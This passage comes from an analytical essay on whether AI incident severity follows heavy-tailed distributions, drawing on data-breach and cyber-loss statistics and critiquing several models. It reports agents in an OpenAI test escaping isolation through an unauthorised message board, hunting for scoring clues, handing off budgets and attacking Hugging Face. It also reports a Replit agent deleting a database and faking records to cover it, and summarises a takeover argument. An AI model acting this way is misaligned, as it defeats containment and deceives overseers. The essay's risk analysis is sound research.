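Most incidents may also fall into the lowest severity levels. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used ratings of impact on national security as a stand-in for the severity of self-driving car incidents, and found that 96% were negligible or minor. Three were "substantial", including one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. National security is an odd measure of a road accident, and the study recommends established injury scales instead. It also suggests checking the ratings against the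 crash reports that American regulators collect and the serious-incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires.

Better ratings would not solve the problem of selection. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a wrong answer, so the press reports a larger share of severe incidents than of mild ones. If severity has a density proportional to x^(−α) and the chance of coverage is proportional to x^c, the recorded incidents have a density proportional to

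x^(−(α − c)).

If an incident 100 times as severe is 10 times as likely to reach the press, then c = 0.5. An α estimated from press reports would then be about 2, which implies an infinite mean, even if the true α is 2.5 and the mean is finite. The bias disappears above the severity at which the press covers every incident, but nobody knows what that severity is.

The AIID also mixes very different kinds of events. About half of the incidents are intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. A single exponent fitted to scams, car crashes and biased hiring software together would probably not describe any of them. Because AI systems change quickly, incidents from 2018 are a poor guide to what current models might do.

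The published fits closest to AI severity measure other quantities, such as press coverage. *RiskNet* (2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. It infers a power law with α ≈ 2.53 for the number of reports per incident from a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. However, a celebrity deepfake may get more coverage than a fatal error in a hospital. RiskNet also contains about 36 times as many incidents as the MIT tracker, so the number of known AI incidents depends heavily on who counts them and how.

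*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) scores the severity of errors by 21 open-weight language models on a scale with eight levels above zero, and compares several distributions for each model. The stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and the exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a log-normal fitted best for any model. The paper acknowledges that a bounded scale cannot support claims about the extreme tail, and uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean that scores fall off more slowly than an exponential. If the scores work like earthquake magnitudes, with each step multiplying the harm, even exponentially distributed scores imply a power law for harm. The scores also describe mistakes in text, whose consequences depend on what readers do with them.

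### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimate of how often AI incidents occur, made by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm in the AI insurance business. The estimate compares an index of incidents with an index of use, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. The use index averages figures for users, messages, computation and business spending, counting business spending twice.

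By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. When the analysts left out any one data series, the fall was between 69% and 89%. Leaving out two at a time reversed the trend in only one of 36 cases, and in that case the remaining incident data barely covered 2023.

These checks show that the fall does not depend on one series, but they cannot correct errors that the series share. Trout and colleagues note that the comparison has only three annual data points and mixes actual harm with misuse that companies prevented and with allegations in lawsuits. They add that companies have reasons to hide failures, and they suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the fall. The only comparison within one company gives much weaker support. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's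 moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. But OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some real improvement.

Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are rising. In a well-known case from 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies. This evidence consists of a few prominent cases, some of them unproven allegations, and does not include a trend fitted to measured losses.

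Even a measured rise in the largest losses would not show that the tail is getting heavier. The incident index almost quadrupled, and more incidents tend to produce a larger worst loss even if the severity distribution stays the same. The fall in incidents per unit of use is therefore compatible with the rise in the largest losses, and neither shows the shape of the tail.

### Data breaches

Data breaches are much better documented, partly because all 50 American states require organisations to report them. The usual measure of severity is the number of personal records exposed, such as names with passwords or card numbers. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with b = 0.7 ± 0.1, or α = 1.7. The distribution looked the same in different years and in business,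 education, government and medicine.

They tested the power law against a stretched exponential, which fitted no better above the cut-off, but not against a log-normal. Other researchers later found that a log-normal describes breach sizes well. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a log-normal that fits the whole range of sizes can look like a power law in its upper part.

Maillart and Sornette also offer an explanation for the exponent. An organisation cannot lose more records than it holds, and in their data the largest breaches grew roughly as S^1.3, where S is the number of employees. The share of organisations with at least S employees is roughly proportional to 1/S. If an intruder who gets in is about as likely to take most of the records as a few, then

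P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−1/1.3) ≈ x^(−0.77),

which is within the error of the measured 0.7. They inferred the assumption about intruders from this match, so the match does not independently confirm it. Still, the account suggests that the tail of breach sizes comes largely from the unequal sizes of databases.

The tail of the distribution later grew heavier. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) estimated from 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records that b fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, although such breaches became hardly more frequent. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) traced the change to hacking by outsiders. Hacks of more than a million records became 19% more frequent each year, while breaches from lost hardware, accidental disclosure and insiders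 showed no clear trend. For hacks since 2014, b was about 0.35. A breach above the cut-off has a 1 in 126 chance of being at least 1,000 times the cut-off when b is 0.7, and a 1 in 11 chance when b is 0.35. Within a decade, an insurer still relying on the earlier estimate would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The 2016 study also shows that a statistical estimate of the largest possible breach can be far too low. It found strong evidence that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, and projected that this limit would grow by half within five years. By September 2017, the known breaches included one of 3 billion records, 15 times the estimated limit. The fitted ceiling had stayed close to the largest breaches seen so far, as such estimates usually do. The researchers also had to leave out almost 40% of the breaches in the full data set because their sizes were unknown.

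For hacks since 2014, the 2019 study compared a plain power law, a log-normal and a power law truncated at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack on record. The log-normal and the truncated power law fitted about equally well, and the plain power law fitted significantly worse. This slightly overstates the case for a ceiling, because placing one at or just above the largest observation always improves the fit. The choice of distribution affects forecasts: the plain power law gives a hack of at least 100,000 records a 1 in 56 chance of reaching 10 billion, while the truncated one rules that out.

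A count of records is not a measure of harm, and converting it into money changes the tail. Suppose a breach of x records costs an amount proportional to x^c. Then the cost is at least y when x is at least a constant times y^(1/c), so

P(cost ≥ y) ∝ y^(−b/c),

and the tail index for money is b/c. The 2019 study cites an estimate of c = 0.76 for moderate breaches and one of 0.3 for data that include larger ones. With b = 0.35, the tail index for money is 0.46 in the first case, where the mean is infinite, and 1.17 in the second, where it is finite. The cost per record falls from about $150 in moderate breaches to between $1 and $5 in the largest, so a breach can expose 1,000 times as many records without costing nearly 1,000 times as much.

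### Cyber losses in money

Records of money lost avoid this conversion but are much less complete. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses a commercial database with 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of them, less than 3%, had both a known loss and the company details the researchers needed. If the same share of the 1,498 AI incidents had usable figures, there would be about 43 losses, fewer than the 50 that Clauset and colleagues recommend having above the lower cut-off alone.

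The table gives the losses for some of the event types, in millions of dollars.

| Type of event | Losses | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in processing orders, purchases and the like | 39 | 86.4 | 2.60 |
| Unauthorised collection of data | 113 | 54.7 | 0.45 |
| Malicious data breach | 719 | 24.9 | 0.53 |
| Errors in setting up or maintaining IT systems | 57 | 18.8 | 0.82 |
| Unauthorised contact or disclosure | 1,417 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
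| Accidental disclosure of data | 175 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Extortion | 110 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The mean is at least 12 times the median in every row, as expected with heavy tails. Malavasi and colleagues estimated tail indices mostly below 0.5, which would make the mean infinite for almost every type of event. However, these estimates use many different thresholds, and the lower thresholds probably include losses from outside the tail.

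Average losses also differ greatly by type, from $0.6 million for extortion to $86.4 million for processing errors. Yet a formal comparison did not distinguish a model with a separate tail for each type from one fitted to all types together. Malavasi and colleagues attribute this to the heavy tails, which make even large differences hard to detect. Processing errors and faulty IT systems are probably the closest match to accidental AI failures, but together they account for only 96 losses.

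French police data point to a thinner tail. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed 60,985 losses from complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural and suburban areas. For losses above about €10,000, they estimated b at 1.24, with a 95% interval of 1.21 to 1.26. That implies a finite mean, which they consider necessary for insurance.

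The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Hill's estimator, applied above the same threshold, gives b ≈ 1.04. Under a pure power law, losses above €10,000 would average about €260,000, compared with about €50,000 at b = 1.24. The choice of estimator changes the average fivefold, even with almost 3,000 losses in the tail.

Differences in which losses get recorded could explain much of the gap between the French and American results. The commercial database draws on news, regulators and other public sources, which tend to pick up large losses at large organisations. The police receive complaints from individuals and small businesses, many of whom lost a few hundred euros. Neither set is a random sample of cyber losses, and AI incident records resemble the commercial database more than the police files.

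### A power law with p below 0.001

Decentralised finance, which consists of financial services that run as software on blockchains, seems to offer an ideal record because thefts are public and have a value in dollars. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They report that the losses in 601 technical exploits follow a power law with α ≈ 1.33, and cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.150 (p < 0.001) as support.

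In the test of Clauset and colleagues, such a small p rejects the power law. The same is true of the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against a fitted curve. Elem and Talmon do not name the hypothesis behind their p-value, but the size of D allows a check. For n independent observations and a curve fixed in advance, the probability of a distance of at least D is approximately

2 · e^(−2nD²).

With n = 601 and D = 0.150, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance under a power law is about 4 in a trillion, and it should be even lower for a curve fitted to the data. If the fit covers all 601 losses, this is strong evidence against a power law over that range. The observed and fitted curves differ by up to 15 percentage points, which is much more than the trivial deviations that can lead to rejection in very large samples. Dependence between exploits probably doesn't explain the gap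 either, since even 100 independent losses would rarely differ that much from their own fitted curve.

The p-value could instead come from a test of a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential. A small p would then show that the losses are not exponential, which is plausible, but log-normal losses are not exponential either. Elem and Talmon also point out that fewer than 50 exploits caused about 80% of the losses. That is good evidence that losses are concentrated, but a log-normal with σ = 2.2 would produce the same concentration.

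It is also unclear whether their α is the density exponent, which would make the tail index b 0.33, or the tail index itself, which would make b 1.33. The chance that a loss reaches 100 times the lower cut-off is about 1 in 5 if b = 0.33 and 1 in 460 if b = 1.33. Neither value matches the concentration they report. If a power law covered all 601 losses, the worst 50 would cause almost all of the harm at b = 0.33 and about 54% at b = 1.33.

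*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) interprets the p-value the opposite way, correctly taking a high value to mean that the test does not reject the power law. It fits a power law to the weighted number of victims in small cyber catastrophes, the "kittens" of the title, and reports p = 0.524 with α = 1.74, or b = 0.74. At that value of b, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The power law passes the test, but this does not rule out a log-normal. The value of b is close to Maillart and Sornette's 0.7, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies count different things.

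In decentralised finance, the choice of events matters even more than the test. Elem and Talmon excluded ten "systemic failures", such as the collapses of the Terra currency and the FTX exchange, because no emergency pause could have prevented them. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of emergency pauses, but the ten account for $61.8 billion of the $78.8 billion lost in all 705 incidents, so a curve fitted to the technical exploits leaves out most of the losses.

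### What carries over to AI

Records of data breaches are most relevant to AI systems that leak data or break into other systems. Breaches by AI agents expose the same databases as breaches by human hackers, so their sizes should have a similarly heavy tail. Their frequency could be very different, and the tail could be too if AI makes the largest databases easier to attack.

Maillart and Sornette's explanation may also apply to AI. If the harm from a faulty model grows with the number of people who rely on it, the unequal sizes of AI deployments could produce a heavy tail, much as the unequal sizes of databases do. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of the large models on which AI agents run. Researchers could measure this concentration without waiting for large losses. But the argument applies only to faults that affect many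 users at once, because bad advice to one user does no more harm when millions of others use the same model.

Exponents estimated from other digital losses do not carry over to AI. A tail index for stolen records is weak evidence about deaths, since even converting records to money can turn an infinite mean into a finite one. Data thieves look for large databases and rich targets, whereas about half of recorded AI incidents were unintentional. Even an exponent estimated for AI today might not stay accurate, because the tail index for data breaches roughly halved in about a decade and AI systems are changing faster than databases did.

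Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette recommend recording near misses as well as losses, as the nuclear industry does, because analysts can learn as much about a danger from an attack that narrowly failed as from one that succeeded. Compilers of AI incident databases could also record the number of deaths, the money lost and the number of people affected wherever reports give these figures, and mark incidents that involve the same faulty model. Analysts could then at least count independent events and measure them in a single unit, which the present ratings do not allow.

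## Arguments that AI failures should be heavy-tailed

AI incident records don't yet measure harm in a common unit, so the case for a heavy tail rests on arguments from researchers and insurers about how AI failures are likely to spread and grow. Some of these arguments show only that losses would be correlated, or that the worst loss could be larger than before, and neither is the same as a heavy tail.

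### Complex and connected systems

The most general argument is based on the kind of system AI is. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a web page that accompanies an AI safety textbook, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually can't attack many people at once, so the worst attacks account for a small share of all victims. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the area burned.

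In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks suggests recognising heavy-tailed systems by asking whether one part can quickly affect many others and whether a single event can start a cascade. Hendrycks expects both answers to be yes if societies put AI models in charge of many decisions, because the models would then interact constantly with people and with one another. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI, its development and its surroundings as complex systems, which are prone to rare but large cascades. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argued that computer systems can both cause rare, extreme events and break down during them.

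The argument assumes that complex, connected systems have heavy tails and that AI and the institutions that use it form such a system. The first assumption is the weak point, because connections make a heavy tail possible but not certain. If each failure in a connected system causes 0.5 further failures on average (m = 0.5), the distribution of cascade sizes has an exponential tail rather than a heavy one. Even a system at its critical point can be safe. Hendrycks's example of such a system is the nuclear reactor, which operators run in that state every day. Control rods and physical feedback keep the reaction from running away by slowing it whenever it speeds up.

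Hendrycks also finds critical points in neural networks. In one study, a network's accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for 100,000 training steps, then rose to almost 100% by one million steps. This result describes how a skill appears during training, not how harm varies from one accident to another.

Hendrycks also urges caution because AI is too new for rare disasters to have shown up in the record. This is correct, and it is a good reason to prepare for very large losses, since someone who doesn't know the loss rate should make a heavy-tailed forecast even when the losses themselves are thin-tailed. But the argument concerns what the forecaster knows, so it is no evidence that severity itself is heavy-tailed, which has to be argued from a particular mechanism.

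### Shared failure

Many people and firms use the same few models, which suggests the following argument:

1. Most deployments depend on a small number of models.
2. A defect in a model affects everyone who depends on it.
3. The harm from a defect adds up across all of those users.
4. Therefore, losses from AI defects are heavy-tailed.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should expect heavy-tailed losses from AI failures because three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. They expect a defect at any one of these providers to hit thousands of insured firms at once, and they call such single points of failure "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions".

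The concentration is real, but it is less clear that a defect affects every firm. Two firms may use different versions of a model, give it different instructions or let it do different things. Angell and colleagues found that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording, so a defect may hurt one firm and never appear at another. A provider outage is a better example of a fully shared failure than a bad answer.

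Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because correlated losses need not be heavy-tailed. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more firms lose money is only about 1 in 5 million. If a single shared defect causes all the failures, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in total. The expected loss is $10 million either way. The shared defect makes an enormous loss far more likely, but the distribution is not heavy-tailed, because no loss can exceed $1 billion.

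Most real defects would fall between these two cases. Suppose that a defect harms each firm with probability p, and that p differs from one defect to the next. When there are many firms, the share of them that a defect harms will be close to its p, so for any share z,

P(share harmed ≥ z) ≈ P(p ≥ z).

The losses then have the same distribution as p, up to the point where every firm loses money. If most defects harm 1 firm in 1,000, a few harm 1 in 100 and very few harm 1 in 10, losses will look heavy-tailed over that range. They won't if nearly every defect harms between 20% and 40% of firms.

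The sizes of deployments give the argument a better basis. Let the number of people who use a deployment have a power-law tail with index d, and let the chance that a deployment suffers a defect be proportional to s^c, where s is its number of users. If each defect affects all the users of one deployment, the number of people affected has a density proportional to

s^(−(d+1)) · s^c = s^(−(d−c+1)),

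so its tail index is b = d − c. With d = 1.5, for example, b is also 1.5 if large and small deployments are equally prone to defects. If large ones attract more attackers, so that c = 0.5, then b falls to 1 and the mean becomes infinite. If developers test large ones more carefully, so that c = −0.5, then b rises to 2.

This version doesn't depend on three providers dominating the market. Suppose they held 40%, 25% and 15% of deployments. A failure of one whole provider could then have only three sizes, and the largest would be 2.7 times the smallest, a narrower range than that of human heights. The wide range has to come from defects in single products, whose user numbers run from a handful to the 100 million people who, as Hendrycks notes, used ChatGPT within two months of its release. Providers could check from their own records whether those numbers follow a power law.

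### Cascades among agents

AI agents are models that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. As firms deploy more of them, agents increasingly act on what other agents write. Hendrycks imagines one agent's mistaken decision setting off harmful decisions by others, possibly including agents that control weapons. The argument for a heavy tail assumes that each agent's failure causes m others on average, with m close to 1, and that harm is proportional to the number of agents that fail. Severity would then follow a power law with α = 3/2 over a wide range.

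An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence for the first of these claims. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained access to private records and code. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* stresses that the 1,200 were separate agents, not copies that one agent had launched.

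Misbehaviour clearly spread between agents. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. But the incident doesn't show that m is close to 1, although a simple calculation would suggest it.

To estimate m from a set of finished cascades, one divides the number of failures that other failures caused by the total number of failures. If K cascades contain N failures altogether, K of those failures started a cascade and the other N − K had a cause within one. The estimate is therefore

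m̂ = (N − K)/N = 1 − K/N.

Treating the attack as one cascade of 700 agents gives an estimate for m of 1 − 1/700, or 0.999. Any single cascade of 700 gives this estimate, whatever the true value of m, so an analyst who looks only at famous incidents will always conclude that m is close to 1. If another 69 agents had each tried something similar and no other agent had followed, there would be 70 cascades with 769 agents in all, and the estimate would fall to 1 − 70/769, or 0.91. A cascade of 700 agents would be extremely rare at that value, which would raise doubts about whether the model fits.

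A proper estimate would therefore need a record of the small cascades, including every case in which an agent broke a rule and no other agent joined in. It would also have to separate the agents' influence on each other from the circumstances they share. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was accidentally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible in this way. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. Two such agents may misbehave in the same way without either influencing the other, and counting one as the cause of the other makes the estimate of m too high.

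New arrivals have a similar effect. OpenAI started further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these agents found the board. If J agents joined in one period, the expected number in the next is

m · J + a,

where a is the number that would have joined anyway. Leaving out a attributes all the growth to recruitment.

Finally, someone would have to work out which agent recruited which. A single post could influence hundreds of readers, and a reader might join only after seeing several posts. The agents also formed what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls a "sprawling hierarchy". METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. If the number of recruits per agent is so uneven that its variance is infinite, the exponent of 3/2 no longer holds. Still, there is data to base an estimate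 on. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, reconstructed the approximate time of each action, and could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them.

The course of the attack suggests that m was above 1, at least on 11 July. In Dobson and colleagues' model of 1,000 components, cascades with m = 2 usually either stopped at once or spread to every component. The attack on Hugging Face likewise drew in nearly all the agents on the board. If other incidents follow this pattern, their size will depend mainly on how many agents share a channel. The severity distribution would then have a separate peak of large events instead of a smooth power law, and that peak could be just as dangerous.

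*Safety Cases* (2024) offers an objection to the premise that failures spread. Designers can arrange AI systems so that a catastrophe happens only if many of them fail together, and can use some systems to keep others in check. A car with a separate brake on each wheel can still stop when one brake fails. If each of four brakes fails 1 time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all four fail together 1 time in a trillion.

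The true rate may be far higher if a common fault can disable all four brakes, and common faults are likely when the same model does the work and checks it. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. Fault tolerance is a good answer to the cascade argument only where someone has shown by testing that the systems don't fail together.

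The last premise, that harm rises in proportion to the number of agents, is also doubtful. Ten agents with access to a payment system could do more damage than 700 without it. A power law for the number of agents would imply a power law for harm only if harm and the number of agents were closely related, and even then the exponent could be different.

### Harm that grows faster than people can stop it

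Hendrycks argues that AI systems may make decisions so quickly that people can't keep up, and that people may then need even more AI to deal with the problems. The mechanism of growth until a random stop turns this concern into an argument with three premises:

1. Harm grows exponentially, at a rate g.
2. People stop it at a constant rate s, which doesn't depend on how large or old the event is.
3. Nothing else ends the event before the harm becomes very large.
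4. Therefore, severity has a power-law tail with b = s/g.

In this model, the argument requires AI to speed up harm more than it speeds up the response, because b depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If AI makes harm grow ten times as fast and people respond no faster, b falls from, say, 2 to 0.2, and the chance that an event grows to 1,000 times its starting size rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 4. If automatic monitoring also makes the response ten times as fast, each event ends sooner but the severity distribution doesn't change.

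Exponential growth is a plausible premise for software that copies itself, but not every fast-moving failure grows that way. According to METR, 53 agents had posted on the main message board three hours after the first message, and 76 had posted after six hours. The doubling time was therefore about half an hour over the first three hours and about six hours over the next three. This shows how soon a process can run short of new participants, although the number of posting agents doesn't measure harm.

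Automatic shutdown and limits on access attack the third premise. A system that always shuts down at a certain point truncates the tail there. One that sometimes fails has a different effect. Suppose that the shutdown should trigger when harm reaches a size L, measured in multiples of the starting size, and that it fails with probability ε, independently of everything else. For x above L,

P(X ≥ x) = ε · x^(−s/g).

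A shutdown at severity L that sometimes fails reduces the probability of every severity above L by the same factor, but leaves the tail index b unchanged. With b = 0.5, the chance that harm grows a millionfold is 1 in 1,000 without a shutdown and 1 in 100,000 with one that works 99% of the time. Without the shutdown, people would have to respond two thirds faster to get the same reduction at that size. An imperfect shutdown is therefore well worth having, but it does not truncate the tail.

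Limiting each agent may also fail to limit the size of the whole event. In the July incident, the agent that started the message board was running low on its computing budget. It handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, about two days after the attack had begun in earnest. A time limit on the entire test would have capped the length of the attack, which the agents' separate budgets did not do.

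Restricting an agent's access can limit the total harm it does, however fast that harm grows. An agent that can change only one database can't destroy any others. Hendrycks recommends giving AI systems no more access than their tasks require and keeping especially powerful ones relatively isolated from the rest of society. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could help to develop "circuit-breakers" for an economy of agents. These measures would cap the harm if they held. But OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, so a limit that exists only in the design is weak evidence that the tail is truncated.

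### Greater capability and wider access

AI systems are becoming more capable, and people are giving them more access to money, software and infrastructure, so a single failure can do more harm than before. Some people conclude that the tail of the severity distribution is getting heavier.

There is good evidence for the premises. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They also cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An agent's access can matter as much as its skill. In one of their examples, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

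A higher ceiling does not by itself make the tail heavier, so the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a loss that is equally likely to be any amount up to $1 trillion has a very high ceiling but no heavy tail. Greater capability could raise the ceiling, make every loss larger or lower the tail index, and these changes have different effects. The table shows the effect of making one change at a time to a power law with x_min = 1, b = 1 and a ceiling of 1,000 units.

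| Change | Loss of at least 100 | Loss of at least 5,000 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 111 | impossible | 6.9 |
| Ceiling rises to 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,300 | 11.5 |
| All losses and the ceiling become 10 times larger | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 69 |
| Tail index falls to 0.5 | 1 in 14 | impossible | 32 |

Only the last row has a heavier tail in the sense of a lower tail index. Multiplying every loss by ten makes large losses much more common but doesn't change the slope on a log-log plot below the ceiling.

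The objection is right about the shape of the distribution but gives little reassurance. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold hardly changes the probability of a loss of 100 units, so a record of moderate losses would look almost the same. But the mean rises by two thirds, and previously impossible losses become possible. For anyone preparing for the worst case, a rising ceiling may matter more than a falling tail index, and past losses give less warning of it.

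Capability could also make the tail heavier indirectly, through the access agents are given. If some agents can access one person's email and others the systems of a whole bank, the harm a typical fault can do will vary enormously. Severity would then be heavy-tailed because access is so unequal, much as in the argument from deployment sizes. Supporting this argument would require measuring how access varies across the agents in use at one time, not just showing that the most capable agent is more powerful than last year's.

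### Perrier's threshold model

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the most mathematical argument. It uses catastrophe theory, the study of systems that change suddenly when some quantity passes a critical value. Perrier assumes that an AI system is safe while a control parameter A, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, stays below a critical value A_c. A varies at random, and once it passes A_c, the system moves to a harmful state and causes a loss Y.

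The paper's theorem states that, for large y,

P(Y > y) = P(A ≥ A_c + η(y)),

where η(y) is a small offset that shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that estimating the probability of an extreme loss is practically the same as estimating the probability of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a tail like a power law.

The proof assumes that harm goes to infinity as A approaches A_c from above. In that case, the worst losses happen when A is only just past the threshold, and losses become smaller as A moves further away. A loss above y therefore requires A to lie close to A_c, so the correct statement is

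P(Y > y) = P(A_c < A < A_c + η(y)).

The paper states the inequality backwards. As y grows, the probability in the theorem approaches P(A ≥ A_c), a fixed positive number, but the probability that a finite loss exceeds y must fall to zero.

The correct version does give a power law. Perrier assumes that the harmful state grows as (A − A_c)^(−m) and that the loss grows as that state to the power p, so the loss is Y = (A − A_c)^(−mp), leaving out constants. This m is unrelated to the m of a cascade. This is the mechanism of severity near a threshold, with A − A_c as the safety margin and γ = mp. If A has a positive density at the threshold, the tail index is b = 1/(mp) and the shape parameter of extreme value theory is ξ = mp.

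The error greatly changes the probabilities. Suppose A follows a standard normal distribution, the threshold is 2, and mp = 1. The chance of a loss above 100 is about 1 in 1,900, but the paper's inequality gives 1 in 45. For a loss above a million, the correct figure is 1 in 19 million, but the inequality gives 1 in 44.

Later in the proof, Perrier switches to a different assumption, under which the loss starts near zero at the threshold and grows as (A − A_c)^(mp). The inequality now points the right way, because a large loss requires A to be far above the threshold:

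P(Y > y) = P(A > A_c + y^(1/(mp))).

But the offset now grows with y instead of shrinking to zero, which contradicts the theorem. The threshold also no longer creates the heavy tail, because the tail's shape depends on how likely A is to take very large values. If A has an exponential tail with rate r, the probability of a large loss is proportional to exp(−r · y^(1/(mp))). This is a Weibull tail, which is heavy only if mp > 1 and is never a power law. If A has a power-law tail with index a, the loss has one with index a/(mp).

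| Loss once A passes A_c | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|
| Infinite at the threshold, then falls as (A − A_c)^(−mp) | Power law with b = 1/(mp) |
| Grows as (A − A_c)^(mp), and A has an exponential tail | Weibull, heavy only if mp > 1 |
| Grows as (A − A_c)^(mp), and A has a power-law tail with index a | Power law with b = a/(mp) |
| Jumps to a fixed size J | Nothing above J |

Perrier matches ξ to 1/(mp), which is wrong in general under either assumption. If harm is infinite at the threshold, 1/(mp) is the tail index, and ξ is its reciprocal, mp. Confusing the two when mp = 2 turns a tail index of 0.5 into one of 2. The chance that a loss that has reached a given size in the tail also reaches 1,000 times that size then falls from 1 in 32 to 1 in a million, and the mean changes from infinite to finite.

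The paper's working example doesn't fit its assumptions either. It describes the system with the potential

V(x) = x³ − A·x,

whose stable states are the values of x at which V has a local minimum. There is one at x = √(A/3) when A is positive, and there is none when A is negative. The critical value is therefore zero. Just above it, the state is close to zero and so is the loss, although the theorem needs an infinite loss there. Below it, where the model needs a safe state, there isn't one.

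The corrected argument is valid if harm becomes infinite, or at least extremely large, just past a threshold and then declines. This is a strange assumption for most of the parameters Perrier suggests. For computing power, it would mean that slightly too much is more dangerous than far too much. A sudden jump to a fixed level of harm seems more natural, but it produces a cluster of similar losses rather than a power law. The expected size of a cascade does grow without limit as its m approaches 1 from below, so a system's distance from m = 1 is a better candidate for the parameter.

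Perrier recommends monitoring such parameters and keeping them away from their thresholds. That advice is sound despite the errors, because a parameter that never reaches its threshold causes no loss under any of these assumptions. But to follow it, developers would first have to identify the parameter for a real AI system and find its threshold, and Perrier doesn't specify what the parameter would be.

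## Arguments for a different shape

Fitting one heavy-tailed curve to AI failures assumes that small and large failures come from the same process, that nothing limits their size, and that the process stays the same long enough to measure. Some researchers reject the first assumption because they expect that a capable AI with unintended goals will either fail harmlessly or take control, with little in between. Others expect containment and repair to limit the size of failures, or think that AI changes too fast to have a stable distribution. These views also imply different chances that a limited failure will come before a catastrophic one.

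### All or nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". By superintelligence they mean AI that could defeat humanity if it tried. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An AI too weak to take control is also too weak to do enormous damage by trying. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.
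2. An AI strong enough to take control does not make a clumsy attempt that people can stop.
3. Few systems fall between these two levels.
4. Therefore, failed takeovers that cause moderate harm will be rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out medium-sized disasters of other kinds, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. The full severity distribution could therefore combine an ordinary tail with a separate peak at the top:

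P(X ≥ x) = (1 − q) · S(x) + q, for x up to H,

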